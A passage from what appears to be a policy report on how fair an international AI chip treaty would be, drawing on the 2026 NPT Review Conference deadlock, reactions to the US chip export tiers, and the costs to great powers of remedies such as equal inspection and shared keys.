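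A dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the deadlock at the 2026 NPT Review Conference. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The dispute was partly about unequal enforcement, since the United States, a nuclear power, had bombed a member accused of violations and wanted the text to name only that member. But Iran was not simply a victim of double standards, because IAEA governors had found it in breach of its obligations.

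The draft would have disappointed many states even if the United States and Iran had agreed. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The final version also omitted the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five for the lack of meaningful new steps. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned them that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep their obligations if the nuclear powers neglected theirs.

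Most of the states frustrated with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty have so far protested without leaving it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty.

Resentment of unequal enforcement has mainly led states to resist new obligations. Brazil, for example, has refused an additional agreement that would give the IAEA wider access, and it links further restrictions to progress on disarmament. Similar resistance could do more damage to a chip treaty, because members might have to lower its limits on computation every few years as training methods improve. A country that had accepted the original treaty could refuse each revision.

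### Reactions to the American chip tiers

When the United States announced its chip tiers in January 2025, it left most EU members out of the top tier. The European Commission objected the same day. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk".

The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions" in the EU's single market. Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) protested that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

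Poland's response is the most informative. Its embassy in Washington asked why the United States had put Poland in the second tier of its AI chip export restrictions, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. The Polish foreign ministry's *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025) records that Poland also raised its concern with the American ambassador. President Andrzej Duda said he regretted that Poland was not among the countries "most trusted by the United States", according to a translation published by Small Wars Journal.

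Yet Poland had little immediate need for more chips. After the United States decided to drop the tiers, Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said the two-year quota had been "five times more than we need", as quoted in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. If he meant the full cap of about 50,000 chips, Poland needed about 10,000. He explained that "we were annoyed there were some categories and groups".

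The Polish research institute PISM (2025) also expected no noticeable effect in the short term, though it worried about later effects. It questioned the exclusion of Israel, Switzerland and many EU countries from the top tier.

These governments objected mostly to ranking below their peers and did not complain that the United States had placed no limits on itself. Countries may therefore care more about how their neighbours and allies are treated than about a superpower's privileges, which they largely expect. A chip treaty that ranked some EU members below others might provoke more European opposition than one that gave the United States and China special rights.

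India negotiated with the United States, and in February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India.

None of this shows how the same governments would respond to a treaty, because the tiers were an American export rule that other countries could neither join nor reject.

Developing countries have mainly asked for access to AI and a say in its governance. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali backed a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund. That July the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for a central UN role in governing AI and for fairer access to it. India's AI summit in February 2026 also emphasised access.

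In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but both exclude military uses. A month later, the United States rejected centralised international control of AI at the Security Council. Governments have said very little in these forums about what terms they would accept for inspections or governed chips. Their demands suggest many would want computing power in return, much as non-nuclear states wanted reactors.

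### Buying chips elsewhere

A state that rejects governed chips needs another supplier. Suppose a treaty gives a state access to chips worth 10, and the state counts inspections as a loss of 2 and the unfairness as a loss of 3. Joining is still worth 5, so the state joins under protest. If another supplier offers weaker chips worth 6 without inspections, the state will refuse the treaty.

Commentators have predicted that many countries would look for other suppliers. Industry experts cited in Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) warned that the tiers in the US chip export limits might push countries towards China. CSIS argues that tracking features in American chips could help competitors in countries such as France, Germany and Israel, because buyers might see their products as more neutral.

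CSIS compares these features to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption chip designed to let the government read users' messages. Foreign companies advertised alternatives that promised more privacy. CSIS also cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which had reconsidered or dropped purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly because they feared American control through its software. The F-35 is an imperfect comparison because cost also mattered, particularly in Switzerland, and because governments can choose among several good fighters but have few substitutes for the best AI chips.

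Governments have taken more modest steps. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the statement almost immediately. The United States had just warned that using those chips could violate its export rules. In June, an American official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, which would have left few for export.

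The EU and India are both funding chip design, but neither could replace Nvidia soon. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories", large publicly supported data centres, will probably still need American chips. China has gone furthest, and CSIS reports that China has used American export controls to justify large investments in its own chip companies.

Other countries had few good alternatives in late 2026, so they might accept unequal terms for now. They could stop accepting them once China has enough chips to export.

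### What each remedy would cost a great power

The sponsors of a chip treaty could make it less one-sided in several ways.

| Remedy | What other states would gain | What a great power would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inspection of the sponsors | Evidence that the rules bind everyone | Some secrecy, and money for the inspections |
| Shared keys | A say over the rules on their chips | The ability to change those rules alone |
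| Independent findings | An official verdict against a strong violator | Control over the verdict |
| Guaranteed supply | Chips that a trade dispute cannot cut off | Leverage over buyers |
| Automatic suspension of benefits | A penalty that needs no vote | Its own benefits, if inspectors catch it |

Equal inspection would cost the United States and China relatively little extra if they already had to inspect each other. To avoid a repeat of what happened with Johnson's offer, the treaty would have to let inspectors choose the sites and fund their visits. Arms Control Wonk suggests that the IAEA might divide its costs according to how much inspection each country requires. Under the same rule, the countries with the most AI chips would pay the most. These payments should be compulsory, because inspectors who depend on gifts from a great power may hesitate to offend it.

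Equal inspection would probably not satisfy everyone. Arms Control Wonk argues that more inspections in nuclear-weapon states would probably not win much support for other treaties, because most non-nuclear states care more about disarmament. Members of a chip treaty might likewise care more about whether the leading states restrain their AI development than about who gets inspected.

A great power would give up more by sharing keys. If other approvers had to sign every change to the chips' rules, the United States could not tighten or loosen them quickly in a crisis. If the keys also controlled operating licences, other states could threaten to disable American chips. Aarne and Petrie see this as an advantage because states that are behind in AI could use the threat to negotiate for a slower pace or a share of the technology. The leading state would see that bargaining power as a danger.

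A supplier could give up little by guaranteeing a limited supply of chips. The United States, for example, could have promised Poland all the chips it needed and still sent it far fewer than the quota allowed. A guarantee to a larger or less trusted buyer would give up more leverage and increase the risk of diversion. Any guarantee should cover only governed chips, up to a fixed number. Without these limits, it could shorten a buyer's breakout time, much as Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed states to approach a nuclear weapon lawfully.

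Leading states could also share AI models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a recipient could pay a market price to run a model privately on its own governed chips. The chips would stop the recipient from copying the model or removing its safeguards, and the seller could not later take the model back. The recipient would then depend less on the seller's goodwill, though the seller would lose some of its technological lead.

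Automatic suspension could make a treaty less equal if it cut off only chip supply. A small importer would feel the loss quickly, while the United States could keep designing its own chips. To avoid this, the treaty would also have to suspend something a great power valued, such as its power to sign off on rule changes or its right to inspect its rival. Losing inspection rights would hurt most, but if both powers had cheated, the suspended one could no longer inspect for its rival's violations, so suspending its sign-off power is safer.

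A great power that never cheated would still give something up by accepting shared keys and guaranteed supply, but it would lose very little by accepting independent findings and automatic suspension, apart from the risk of a mistaken verdict. If it refused both of these last two measures, other states would have a reason to doubt that it intended to comply.
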